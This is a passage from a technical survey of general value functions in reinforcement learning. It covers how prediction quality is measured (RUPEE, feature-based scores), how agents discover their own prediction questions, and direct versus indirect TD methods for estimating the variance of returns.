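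Kearney and Oxton acknowledge that other theories of signs do without Generality. They reply that adopting one of those theories would not help an agent reason about objects, which researchers have found exceptionally hard to do in predictive terms. This seems right, since the wall example is convincing whether or not one accepts Peirce's theory.

They conclude that predictions are not enough because of how predictive systems are organised, not how they learn. They suggest that a model relating many predictions to one another might provide Generality. Since a set of GVFs can itself form a one-step model, their argument counts against an unconnected collection of GVFs but does not rule out a structured one.

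### Estimating an error the agent cannot see

The correct value of a GVF is an average over every future that could follow from a state. The agent experiences only one of those futures per visit, and it may never return to exactly the same state. It therefore cannot compute its true error, the difference between its prediction and that average.

The usual substitute is the *empirical return error*. The agent stores the most recent cumulants in a buffer and uses them to work out, after a delay, roughly what the return from an earlier step turned out to be:

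G̃ = c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + … (to the end of the buffer)

error = G̃ − v(s)

The buffer has to be long enough to hold most of the return. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight, and it takes about 460 steps to reach 99%. At the robotic arm's step rate, the agent has to wait more than 11 seconds before it can score a prediction.

Even with a long buffer, the result may be misleading. If outcomes are random, individual returns differ from a perfectly correct prediction. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, also point out that the error covers only the states the agent happened to visit. A robot that spends the afternoon in one corner is scored only on its predictions about that corner.

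The empirical return error doesn't work for off-policy predictions, because the cumulants in the buffer come from following the behaviour policy, while the prediction is about the target policy. White and colleagues therefore repeatedly interrupted their robot's learning to test its predictions.

### RUPEE

White's thesis offers a measure that an agent can compute off-policy without stopping. It is called RUPEE, for Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, and it estimates the square root of the MSPBE, the error that gradient-TD methods reduce. Besides the TD error δ, the trace e and the second set of weights h, which the learner already has, it needs a running average m and a small constant β₀:

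1. τ ← (1 − β₀)τ + β₀
2. β ← β₀/τ
3. m ← (1 − β)m + βδe
4. RUPEE = √|h · m|

Lines 1 and 2 keep the starting value of m from distorting the average. If τ starts at 0 and β₀ = 0.1, then β is 1 on the first step, 0.53 on the second and 0.37 on the third, and it settles at 0.1. A larger β₀ gives more weight to recent steps and so makes the average shorter. (Kearney and colleagues describe the effect the other way round, but this is what their formula implies.)

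Line 3 keeps a running average, m, of δe, the ordinary TD update. Line 4 combines m with h. Training moves h towards E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δe], the last two factors of the MSPBE, so h · m estimates the MSPBE. Line 4 takes the absolute value because m and h are estimated separately, and their product can briefly be negative.

A RUPEE near zero means only that the GVF is close to the best its features allow, which may still be poor. Suppose a GVF has a single feature that is always 1, and λ = 0. Its MSPBE is then the square of its average TD error, which is zero whenever the positive and negative errors cancel out. Such a GVF can score perfectly even though it predicts the same number in every situation. RUPEE is therefore useful for tracking the progress of one GVF, but poor for comparing GVFs with different features.

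### An estimator that repeats the last signal

Kearney and colleagues constructed a simple case in which the less useful of two estimators has the lower error. The cumulant is a square pulse, a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and then drops back. The discount is γ = 0.3, so the correct prediction starts to rise shortly before the pulse begins and starts to fall shortly before it ends. One estimator repeats the last value of the signal. The other rises and falls ahead of the pulse, but its values are somewhat inaccurate.

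The repeater can have the lower error if, for example, the pulse lasts from step 0 to step 19 and the anticipating estimator always outputs 80% of the correct value. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ puts the table's values on the scale of the signal.

| Step | Signal | Correct value | Repeater | Anticipator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
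| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeater is badly wrong just before each jump and right everywhere else, and its absolute errors add up to about 2.9. The anticipator's add up to 4, because it is off by 0.2 for nearly the whole pulse. But if the signal stands for a collision, only step −1 matters, and at that step the anticipator gives a clear warning while the repeater gives none.

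The ranking depends on the error measure. Squaring the errors penalises large misses more heavily, and the anticipator then does better on this pulse, with about 0.8 against the repeater's 2.2. But on a pulse of more than about 56 steps, the repeater would do better again. Any average over time gives most of its weight to the long stretches when nothing changes.

A perfect prediction would both anticipate the pulse and have zero error, so none of this contradicts Horde's account in the ideal case. The difficulty is in ranking imperfect predictions, the only kind a robot has. In the 2023 version of their study, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski extend the warning to laser welding and self-driving vehicles, where engineers also judge GVFs by their error.

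### Touch predictions in Minecraft

Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent builds further predictions on a bad one. They used a 30-by-30-block pen in the video game Minecraft, with walls two blocks high. Each wall had a base of a different colour and a silver column in the middle. The agent's input was 100 randomly chosen pixels from a 320-by-480-pixel image, and one bit that showed whether it was touching something.

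The lowest-level GVF, *touch*, predicts whether the agent would feel a surface if it reached out. Two more GVFs, *touch-left* and *touch-right*, use the output of *touch* as their cumulant, so they predict what the touch prediction would be if the agent turned left or right. The design simplifies a thought experiment by Mark Ring, in which an agent builds a sense of space from such predictions.

The researchers built the system twice. In one version the touch GVF used tile coding, and in the other its only feature was a *bias bit*, which is always 1. A GVF with only a bias bit has a single weight and outputs that weight everywhere. Its prediction changes only because it keeps learning. The weight rises while the agent is touching a wall and falls afterwards, so the prediction follows the touch sensor without anticipating touch. At the next level, both versions used the same kind of features,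 which combined the pixels, the touch bit and the touch prediction, so only the touch prediction differed.

There were 30 trials of 250,000 steps each. The bias-bit version of touch accumulated RUPEE more slowly than the tile-coded version, so an engineer choosing by RUPEE would have kept the wrong one. At the next level, the GVFs built on the bias bit had a slightly higher RUPEE, but the difference was too small to be much of a warning.

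The predictions themselves were very different. Kearney and colleagues averaged 150 cases in which the agent walked up to a wall and turned left, which puts the wall on its right. The touch-right GVF built on tile coding matched the true situation fairly well. The one built on the bias bit predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned, and the corresponding touch-left GVF predicted a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from the wall. Better features at the second level could not help, because these GVFs were learning to predict a wrong signal.

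The single constant feature is an extreme choice that an engineer would have rejected immediately. The experiment therefore shows that a useless prediction can have a low RUPEE, but not how often this happens with plausible features. The researchers could detect the failure only because the pen was simple enough for them to know the truth about every position. An agent in a more complicated environment would not have that truth to compare its predictions against.

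### Inspecting the features

As a remedy, Kearney and colleagues propose checking whether a GVF's features are relevant to what it predicts. They gave each weight w its own step size α, which the agent adjusts as it learns and which shrinks as the weight settles. Their measure is the average of |w|/α over the active features. It is high when a GVF relies on features with large weights that have stopped changing.

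In a repeat of the Minecraft experiment, step sizes alone were enough to detect the problem at the second level. They shrank over time for the GVFs built on tile coding but stayed at about 0.25 for those built on the bias bit. Step sizes did not distinguish the two touch GVFs late in learning, however, because the bias bit's step size had also shrunk. A score that included the weights did distinguish them, because the bias bit's small weight kept its score low while the tile-coded version's score rose.

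This improves on RUPEE in this experiment, and an agent can compute it at every step without knowing the truth. It gives the agent a reason to trust a prediction beyond its record of success, which is roughly what Kearney and Pilarski asked for.

Scores on this measure are not directly comparable across different signals, because doubling the scale of a cumulant doubles the weights. Kearney and colleagues compared pairs of GVFs that estimated the same quantity and did not propose a threshold above which a prediction is good enough. More importantly, a prediction can score highly without being useful. If a sensor always reads 200, a GVF can predict it accurately from a bias bit alone. The bias bit would end up with a large, stable weight and a high score, but the prediction would hardly help the agent decide anything. The measure can therefore help an agent choose between two GVFs that estimate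 the same quantity, but not judge whether that quantity is worth predicting.

### Learning which questions to ask

In most applications of GVFs, engineers choose the questions. The agent can instead adjust its questions according to how much they help with its main task. Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, credit the basic method to Veeriah and colleagues (2019). It uses two neural networks. The *main network* learns the task and the answers to a set of GVF questions. The *question network* produces the cumulants and, in some versions, the discounts. It can use observations from a few steps later, because a cumulant describes what happens next and the agent needs it only for learning, not for acting.

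No one can tell the question network what a good question is, so it learns from a *meta-gradient*. This measures how a small change in the questions would have changed the main network's performance after some further learning. Let w be the weights of the main network and η those of the question network. Let J(w) be the loss on the main task and A(w; η) the error of the GVF answers. The main network takes several learning steps of the form

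w ← w − α∇[J(w) + κA(w; η)]

where ∇ is the slope with respect to w and κ sets how much the GVFs count. The question network then changes η in the direction that would have reduced J after those steps. The GVF error A does not enter into this second update, so there is no reward for questions that are merely easy to answer.

A toy case with one weight shows the effect. Let J = (w − 3)² and A = (w − η)², with w = 0, η = 1, α = 0.1 and κ = 1. One learning step moves w to 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 0.8, where J is 4.84. With η = 1.1, the step would move w to 0.82, where J is about 4.75, so the meta-gradient raises η. In a real network, the GVFs and the main task share features instead of a single weight, and a good question pushes those features in a direction that helps the main task.

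### Questions about objects

Nath and colleagues wanted the questions to be about the objects in an image, so they used *slot attention*, a network module that divides an image among a fixed number of slots and learns by trying to reconstruct the image from them. Each slot tends to represent one object. The question network turns each of five slots into a cumulant, and the agent uses the five resulting GVF predictions as inputs when choosing actions. The question network learns only the cumulants, and the discount is the same as for the main task.

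One test was a small world of four rooms, where the agent earned 5 points for collecting a red object and 10 for then collecting a blue one. When the objects stayed in fixed places, a standard agent without GVFs did slightly better than the others. When the objects moved after every episode, the object-based agent learned much faster than both the standard agent and an agent using Veeriah's method. It also earned more on average in two video games that presented a new level after every episode. Its advantage was small in a task with moving obstacles.

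In the four-room world, Nath and colleagues could also see what the agent had learned. The GVFs for the red and blue objects each had high values near their own object, so each worked as a rough measure of distance to it. But when the researchers compared several kinds of GVF as inputs, hand-designed GVFs performed best. Discovery is therefore most useful where nobody knows the right questions in advance.

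These results fit Kearney and Oxton's argument rather well. The agent makes predictions about distinct objects, but the objects come from slot attention, not the predictions. The method also inherits the weaknesses of slot attention, which depends heavily on colour and tends to put objects of similar colour in the same slot.

### Discovering discounts as well

In *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading*, Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026) have the question network produce both cumulants and discounts, so the agent also learns how far ahead to look. They argue that this suits markets, where a prediction that helps in one period may be useless in the next. The meta-gradient sums the trading loss over several learning steps, which credits questions whose benefit takes time to appear.

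The agent traded 30 stocks from each of four national indices. Orra and colleagues trained it on daily prices from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on prices from January 2024 to March 2025, with a fee of 0.1% per trade. The table shows averages over five training runs, except for buy-and-hold. DeepScalper, a trading agent with a hand-designed extra task of predicting volatility, had the highest return among the other methods on both indices. The Sharpe ratio is return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns.

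| Method | US (DJI): annual return | US: Sharpe ratio | UK (FTSE): annual return | UK: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered GVF questions | 21.8% | 1.46 | 19.2% | 1.12 |
| DeepScalper | 18.2% | 1.22 | 14.3% | 0.69 |
| Same learning algorithm without GVFs | 15.7% | 1.08 | 13.0% | 0.63 |
| Buy and hold | 12.9% | 0.88 | 5.7% | 0.77 |

The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without GVFs, and the agent with discovered questions did better on both indices. But 15 months of past prices is a short test, and the simulation assumes that the agent's trades never affect prices. Higher profits also don't show that the predictions are accurate or what they are about. The study is evidence that GVFs can improve learning, but it doesn't show that they amount to knowledge of the market.

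Meta-gradients evaluate a prediction by whether it helps to earn reward, not by whether it is true. That is close to what Kearney and colleagues wanted, but it ties the agent's knowledge to its current task. Nath and colleagues note that questions learned purely from the task's loss lose their value when conditions change, so they train the slots separately. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that an agent should have to keep learning throughout its life. These include the ability to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful and a predictive model of the world that represents its own uncertainty. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten.

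### Predictive knowledge in words

A language model can state a prediction in a sentence, so there is no need to choose a cumulant and a discount. *Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026) applies the idea of predictive knowledge to agents built on such models. These agents usually learn by reviewing a whole attempt after it ends and writing down a lesson, such as "avoid moving right early", but such lessons depend on the path the agent happened to take. In the paper's method, the agent instead keeps a note for each state about what is likely to follow from it, for example that moving right is dangerous when the agent is next to a pit.

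The first test used FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into pits and often slips sideways. The agent was Qwen3-235B, a large language model that was prompted but not trained for the task. It practised on 50 maps for ten rounds and was then tested on 50 new ones. To keep the comparison fair, the agent carried over only the note on the starting state from round to round. In a version with unusual slipping rules, which the model could not have memorised, performance fell on the new maps by 16% with state notes and by 33% with lessons from whole attempts. Lessons from a single attempt often described a lucky move as safe.

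In another version, the agent did TD learning in words. It worked backwards from the end of each attempt, updating the note for every state it had visited by consulting the note for the next state. The agent began to describe states as "recoverable" or "irrecoverable", depending on whether a safe route to the goal remained. Over the rounds, "irrecoverable" appeared earlier along the path, much as the step counts in the obstacle example spread back from the wall.

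The agent applies the general concept "recoverable" to particular states, which resembles the Generality that Kearney and Oxton found missing from GVFs. The researchers describe the concept as the agent's own, but the model had learned the word and much of its meaning from human text. The result is therefore little evidence of whether an agent could form such a concept from predictions alone.

The researchers also trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model to write and use such notes. After a failed attempt, the model revises its notes and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, it trains on the revised notes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 0.790, compared with 0.757 for the best method based on whole attempts. On ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, it scored 0.422, compared with 0.403. These gains are modest, and training took about 1.5 times as long even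 though the model revised its notes for only a fifth of the states.

Another variant tries out several continuations in a simulator before each move and learns from the final outcome. It did better on chess puzzles than the other training methods, both in training and on new puzzles. However, it needs a simulator that can start from any position, and the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the task. In a related test, the researchers controlled how many of the simulated moves came from a strong chess program. When few did, the model's notes remained well structured but contained more invented claims.

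That last result points to a drawback of using words. π, c and γ define a correct value for a GVF, even if the agent can't observe it. A note such as "this position is risky" has no such definition, and the agent checks it mainly by seeing whether acting on it leads to success. But an agent can succeed with a false note, just as a stranger can find the café with made-up directions.

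## Estimating how widely outcomes vary around a prediction

The correct value of a GVF is a mean, which can be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose a robot correctly predicts that its battery will last another 100 steps on average, and the charger is 40 steps away. If the battery always lasts between 95 and 105 steps, the robot can safely keep working for a while. If the battery lasts 50 steps half the time and 150 steps the other half, the robot should head back soon, because after 20 more steps of work it would have an even chance of getting stranded.

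The *variance of the return* measures this scatter. It is the average squared distance between the return and its mean:

u(s) = E[(G − v(s))²]

With the erratic battery the variance is 2,500, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 50 steps. With the steady battery the variance is at most 25.

An agent could compute the variance of the return from recorded returns, but TD learning can estimate it without waiting for each return to be complete. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016) found in *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* that TD methods needed far less data than Monte Carlo methods to estimate the variance in an option pricing problem.

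An agent can use its estimate of the variance to avoid risky actions, tune its learning or decide how much to explore. The estimate does not measure how much experience the agent has of a state, since a state it has visited only twice may have a low one by chance.

### The λ-return

A TD learner with eligibility traces does not aim at the full return. Its target is the *λ-return*, which mixes the return that the agent goes on to observe with the agent's own prediction for the next state:

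G_λ = c + γ[(1 − λ)v(s′) + λG′_λ]

Here G′_λ is the λ-return from the next step, and γ is the discount on arrival in s′. Suppose c = 1, γ = 0.9, v(s′) = 5 and G′_λ = 7. With λ = 0, the target is the one-step target, 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With λ = 1, it is the full return, 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. With λ = 0.5, it is 6.4.

A low λ gives a steadier target because v(s′) doesn't vary with what happens after s′, but any error in v(s′) carries over into the target. A high λ has the opposite effect. If the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, λ affects how fast the values converge but not what they converge to. The variance of the λ-return does depend on λ, so the agent has to choose which variance to estimate. It needs λ = 1 to judge the risk of running out of battery, and the λ it learns with to judge how noisy its learning targets are.

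### Deriving the variance recursion

Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, showed that an agent can learn this variance with a second TD learner. The derivation starts from the distance between the λ-return and its mean:

1. G_λ − v(s) = c + γ(1 − λ)v(s′) + γλG′_λ − v(s)
2. G_λ − v(s) = δ + γλ(G′_λ − v(s′))
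3. (G_λ − v(s))² = δ² + 2γλδ(G′_λ − v(s′)) + γ²λ²(G′_λ − v(s′))²
4. u(s) = E[δ² + γ²λ²u(s′)]

Line 1 inserts the definition of the λ-return. Line 2 regroups the terms and writes c + γv(s′) − v(s) as the TD error δ. The distance is now δ for this step plus a discounted copy of the same distance one step later. Line 3 squares both sides.

Line 4 takes the average, and the middle term of line 3, the cross term, vanishes. Once the agent has arrived in s′, δ is a fixed number. The differences between the return from s′ and v(s′) average to zero, so they still average to zero when multiplied by δ.

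This step assumes that v is exactly correct and that the Markov property holds, so what happened on the way to s′ does not affect what happens afterwards. If a robot's sensors miss something that makes one lucky step likely to be followed by another, the cross term is positive, and leaving it out makes the variance estimate too low.

Line 4 has the same form as the Bellman equation for a GVF, v(s) = E[c + γv(s′)]. The variance is therefore a GVF too, with δ² as its cumulant and γ²λ² as its discount. After each step, the agent computes δ for the value as usual and then updates the variance:

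δᵤ = δ² + γ²λ²u(s′) − u(s)

u(s) ← u(s) + αᵤδᵤ

Suppose δ = 1.5, γ = 0.9, λ = 1, u(s′) = 3 and u(s) = 4. The target is 2.25 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.68, so δᵤ = 0.68. With αᵤ = 0.1, the new u(s) is 4.068.

Because the discount is squared, the variance has a shorter horizon than the value. At γ = 0.98 and λ = 1, the average horizon is 50 steps for the value and about 25 for the variance.

Sato and colleagues used the simplest case of this method in 2001, with a fixed discount, no traces and on-policy data. Sherstan and colleagues extended it to discounts that change from state to state, to any λ and to off-policy learning. Sherstan's *Representation and General Value Functions* (2020) calls the variance an *introspective* signal, meaning the agent computes it from its own learning process rather than from its sensors.

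### A four-state example

The simplest test in the 2018 paper is a chain of four states that the agent passes through in order before the episode ends. Each step gives a random cumulant with mean 1 and variance 1. Let γ = 1 until the end of the chain.

Counting back from the last state, the correct values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each state's value is 1 more than the value of the state that follows it, so δ = c − 1 on every step, and δ² averages 1. With λ = 0.9, the discount for the variance is 0.81. The last state has a variance of 1, since nothing follows it. The variance is 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81 for the state before it, 1 + 0.81 × 1.81 = 2.47 for the one before that, and 1 + 0.81 × 2.47 = 3.00 for the first state.

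| Steps to the end | Value | Variance, λ = 0 | Variance, λ = 0.9 | Variance, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.47 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 4 |

With λ = 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, as expected for a sum of independent random numbers with variance 1 each. With λ = 0, only the next step counts toward the variance.

### When the value estimate is wrong

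In practice v is never exactly correct, and the variance estimate then includes some of the error in v. In the chain with λ = 1, suppose the agent estimates the last state's value as 1.5 instead of 1 and has all the other values right. On the last step, δ = c − 1.5, and δ² averages 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, where 1 is the true variance and 0.25 comes from the error.

The effect spreads to earlier states. One step further back, δ = c + 1.5 − 2, and δ² again averages 1.25. The method therefore gives a variance of 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 instead of 2, even though this state's own value is correct.

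Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods*, the version of the work published later, put a limit on this kind of error for the full return. Let ε be a number at least as large as two quantities:

- the squared error of the value in the state
- the size of the average sum of discounted cross terms from that state onwards, which no longer vanish when v is wrong

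The variance is then off by at most 3ε. One ε comes from the squared error, and the other two come from the cross terms, which are doubled in line 3. In the example, the state two steps from the end has a squared error of 0. The average TD error there is 0.5 and the next value is 0.5 too high, so the cross term is −0.25. So ε is 0.25 and the limit is 0.75. The actual error is 0.5, which is within the limit.

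The bound shows that a nearly correct value function gives a nearly correct variance, as long as the cross terms also stay small. An agent can't use the bound as a guarantee, because computing ε requires the correct values. Sherstan and colleagues expect the cross terms to partly cancel, since they can be positive or negative, but say that the accumulated error needs more study. The proof in the earlier version of the paper included only one cross term, and the published version corrects this mistake.

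The same mixing happens early in learning, even if nothing is random. Suppose that the cumulant is always 1 and the prediction ends after one step. Both estimates start at 0, and both step sizes are 0.5. On the first visit δ² = 1, so u rises to 0.5. The next two visits lower it to 0.375 and then 0.22, and it keeps falling toward the correct variance of 0. A high u in a new state may therefore mean that outcomes vary widely or only that the agent has not yet learned their average.

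If the features are too coarse to represent the correct values, some of the error never goes away. Bennett (2021), in *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods*, asked what the estimate means in that case. An agent can't remove the remaining error by learning to predict it with the same features. The expected discounted sum of future TD errors equals the correct value minus the estimated value, so the agent could learn this difference as another GVF. But once the values have settled, that GVF would predict zero in every state, because any error the features could reveal would already have been corrected.

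Bennett therefore interprets u as the variance of the environment as the agent experiences it. This matches the earlier reading of "irreducible" as irreducible for a particular agent. Better features can thus lower u even if the environment stays the same.

### The indirect method

The older way to estimate the variance is to learn the average of the squared return, M(s) = E[G²], and subtract the square of the mean:

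u(s) = M(s) − v(s)²

Sobel showed in 1982 that this *second moment* also obeys a recursion. For the full return it is

M(s) = E[c² + 2γcv(s′) + γ²M(s′)]

so an agent can learn M with TD as well. In the four-state chain, c² averages 2, because its variance and its squared mean are both 1. Reading back from the end, M is 2, 6, 12 and 20. Subtracting the squared values 1, 4, 9 and 16 leaves variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same as before. Bennett proved that the two methods always agree when the values are exact.

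During learning, the two methods can give very different estimates. Suppose the value of a state has reached 2 while its second moment is still at its initial value of 0. The estimated variance is then 0 − 2² = −4, but a variance can't be negative. The direct method can't produce a negative number if the agent keeps a table and uses one-step updates with a step size of at most 1, because every update averages numbers that are zero or more. This guarantee doesn't hold with function approximation.

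The indirect method also has to learn larger numbers. In the first state of the chain, the second moment M is 20 and the variance is 4, so a small percentage error in M becomes a large percentage error in the variance. Sherstan and colleagues expect this difference to matter most where returns are large, citing a simulated helicopter that receives a reward of minus one million for crashing.

The example only partly supports their point. If a crash is nearly certain, the second moment is enormous and the variance is fairly small. But if a crash has a probability of 1% and all other rewards are negligible, the second moment is 10 billion and the variance is 9.9 billion. The direct method's targets are clearly smaller only when the mean is large compared with the spread.

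The indirect method had better theoretical support at first. Tamar and colleagues proved that their version converges with linear function approximation. In *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016), Martha White and Adam White extended the method to the λ-return and to off-policy data, and used the resulting algorithm, VTD, to set λ automatically.

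Bennett later proved that the direct method converges with linear features, but only for learners without traces. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps its weights within a fixed region and sees independently drawn transitions, whereas a robot's consecutive steps are not independent. In Bennett's experiments, the method was stable without these restrictions.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) provides a stronger kind of guarantee for the tabular indirect method. It gives a number of steps that is enough to estimate both the mean and the variance to within a chosen error in every state. The agent stores two numbers per state and updates only the state it has just visited. The analysis has to account for the error that enters the second-moment estimate while the agent is still learning the mean, so the indirect method also has a form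 of the mixing problem.

### How the two methods compare in experiments

Sherstan and colleagues compared the direct method with VTD, mostly on the four-state chain and on a random environment with five states. Both methods stored their estimates in a table. They ran most settings 30 times.

On the chain, VTD and the direct method performed about equally well when the value learner and the second learner both had a step size of 0.001. When the value learner was ten times faster, VTD's variance estimate first dropped well below zero, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. When the second learner was ten times faster, both methods overshot, VTD by more. The table shows how much each method changed its variance estimates per episode, summed over the states.

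| Setting | VTD | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal step sizes | 0.00415 | 0.00415 |
| Value learner ten times faster | 0.143 | 0.00387 |
| Second learner ten times faster | 0.142 | 0.0419 |
| Values fixed at the correct answer | 0.0166 | 0.00381 |
| Step sizes set automatically | 0.0752 | 0.00884 |

Equal step sizes help VTD because an unusually high return raises both M and v². If both learners use the same step size, most of the increase cancels when v² is subtracted from M. Otherwise the increase adds noise to the variance estimate, even when the values are perfect. An engineer could set the two step sizes equal, but methods that adjust step sizes automatically, like the one in the last row, tend to give each learner a different one.

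One experiment tested the effect of wrong values by shifting each value in the random environment by a random amount and holding it there. It consisted of 120 runs of 80,000 steps each. VTD's average estimate was closer to the true variance than the direct method's, but its estimates were much noisier. The direct method's estimates drifted upwards, as expected if it counts errors as variance, but its total squared error was still less affected by the wrong values. VTD might therefore suit an agent that can average its estimates over a long time, but an agent that has to act on the current estimate would probably do better with the direct method.

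Traces made little difference. VTD became slightly noisier in two of the five states in the random environment when only the value learner used traces, and the methods performed alike when only the second learner used them.

An agent learning from off-policy data can estimate either of two variances. The first is the variance of outcomes under the target policy, which the agent learns by weighting the variance learner's updates by the importance-sampling ratio ρ. The direct method and VTD estimated this about equally well. The second is the variance of the weighted returns that the agent learns from. To estimate it, the direct method uses (ρδ + (ρ − 1)v(s))² as the cumulant and γ²λ²ρ² as the discount. Both methods found this variance too, but VTD's estimates were noisier.

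The variance of the weighted returns can be infinite. In the earlier example of a robot that drives forward half the time, ρ is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so ρ² averages 2 and the discount for the variance averages 2γ²λ². If γλ = 0.9, this average is 1.62, which is above 1, so the variance grows without limit as the recursion includes more future steps. The variance is finite only if γλ is below about 0.71. White and White did not determine how similar two policies must be in general for the variance to be finite.

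The main weakness of these comparisons is that they used tables with only four or five entries, while a robot may have thousands of overlapping features. Sherstan and colleagues included one test with function approximation, on a 30-state random walk. Over 100 runs, the direct method did far better than VTD, even with the step size that suited VTD best.

Bennett studied a shorter version of this walk, with features too simple to represent the values exactly, and calculated the error each method would end up with for 441 combinations of trace settings. The direct method's worst result was better than VTD's best. In simulations with a constant step size, however, both methods tended to settle above the calculated error, because the value estimates kept fluctuating and the squared fluctuations didn't average out. This matters for robots, which need a constant step size to keep adapting.

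### Predicting the whole distribution

Even the mean and variance together leave out much about how returns are distributed. Suppose one action gives a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability, and another gives about 11 in 99% of cases and about −89.5 in the remaining 1%. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, but only the second carries a small risk of a large loss.

*Distributional* reinforcement learning keeps this information by learning the probabilities of different returns. Bennett compared the direct method with C51, an algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017. C51 covers the range of possible returns with a fixed set of values, originally 51, called *atoms*, and learns a probability for each atom in each state. After a step, it takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies each atom by γ and adds the reward. The resulting values usually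 fall between the original atoms, so C51 divides each value's probability between the neighbouring atoms. It then adjusts the prediction for the earlier state towards this distribution.

For example, if the atoms are 5 apart, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, a next-state return of 5 becomes 5.5. This lies between the atoms at 5 and 10, so 90% of its probability goes to 5 and 10% to 10. The mean is still 5.5, but the split adds a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25 that the environment does not have, so widely spaced atoms exaggerate the scatter.

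On Bennett's random walk, C51 learned more slowly than the direct method at the same step size, and its final variance estimate was less accurate. But its estimates were much steadier, and it tolerated a step size as high as 0.5. C51 was not designed to estimate variance, so the test is weak evidence of how well it predicts other features of the distribution, such as the chance of a very bad outcome.

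Memory and computation also matter for an agent with many GVFs. The direct method roughly doubles both for each prediction. C51 with linear features needs a set of weights for each of its 51 atoms, so the wall-following robot's 13 million weights would become about 660 million.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) describes an agent, STAC, that also uses distributions covering only the next step. STAC predicts the distribution of the next reward plus the discounted mean value of what follows, which is the distributional counterpart of setting λ = 0. An agent that picks the actions with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by mistake. To correct this overestimation, STAC subtracts a multiple β of the predicted standard deviation from each estimate, both when learning values and when improving its policy.

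Özalp compared STAC with DSAC, a method from 2025 that learns the distribution of the full return, and with SAC, which learns only the mean. The comparison used nine simulated control tasks, with five runs each. STAC had the highest final score in four tasks, DSAC in four and SAC in one. On a two-legged robot crossing difficult terrain, for instance, STAC scored 160, DSAC 57 and SAC −51. On a four-legged robot, DSAC scored 7,543 and STAC 6,907. STAC needs only one value network, while the other two methods each use two.

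These results suggest that the full distribution is not always necessary for good control. But Özalp chose β and another setting separately for each task based on how well they performed, which favours STAC. The best β varied widely between tasks. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 almost tripled the score on a hopping robot, but lowered it from 266 to −78 on a lunar lander in strong wind. With the other setting held fixed, the agent did best on three of the nine tasks when it ignored the standard deviation.

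STAC represents its distribution as a normal curve, which a mean and a variance determine completely, so a distributional prediction in this form contains no more information than the pair v and u. To distinguish the two actions that share a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, an agent needs a representation that can take other shapes, such as atoms or *quantiles* (the values below which given fractions of the returns fall).

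## Telling random outcomes from lack of experience

The variance of the return, or even its full distribution, describes how outcomes vary but not how much experience the estimate is based on. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 independent returns from state A, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and four returns from state B, all 0. Both value estimates are about 0. The measured variance is about 1 in A and 0 in B, so an agent that treated low variance as a sign of certainty would trust its estimate for B more.

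That would be a mistake. Confidence in a mean depends on the *standard error*, the typical distance between an average of n independent returns and the true mean:

standard error = √(u/n)

For A this is √(1/1,000), or about 0.03, so the agent's estimate of A's value is quite precise even though it can't predict any single return. For B the formula gives 0, but only because the variance was estimated from just four returns, all of them 0. If B led to a return of −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, its value would be −2.5, and the chance of four zeros in a row would still be 32%. State A therefore has high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, while B has high epistemic and unknown aleatoric uncertainty.

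The figure of 0.03 applies only if all 1,000 returns count equally. With a constant step size, recent returns count more, and the estimate keeps fluctuating. If the agent updates its estimate for A directly from each return with α = 0.1, the standard error settles at about 0.23, however many more returns arrive.

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* treats variance as an agent's assessment of its own certainty, but acknowledges that an agent can't tell a newly added GVF from a genuinely poor one by certainty alone. A new GVF can even look better than an old one, as in state B.

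### Three predictions about the agent's own learning

Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Agents*, proposed that an agent should use several measures of confidence for each GVF. The agent learns each measure with further GVFs, whose cumulants come from its own learning process:

- *visitation*, which has a constant cumulant
- *prediction error*, which has the TD error of the original GVF as its cumulant
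- *variance*, which is the difference between two GVFs, as in the indirect method

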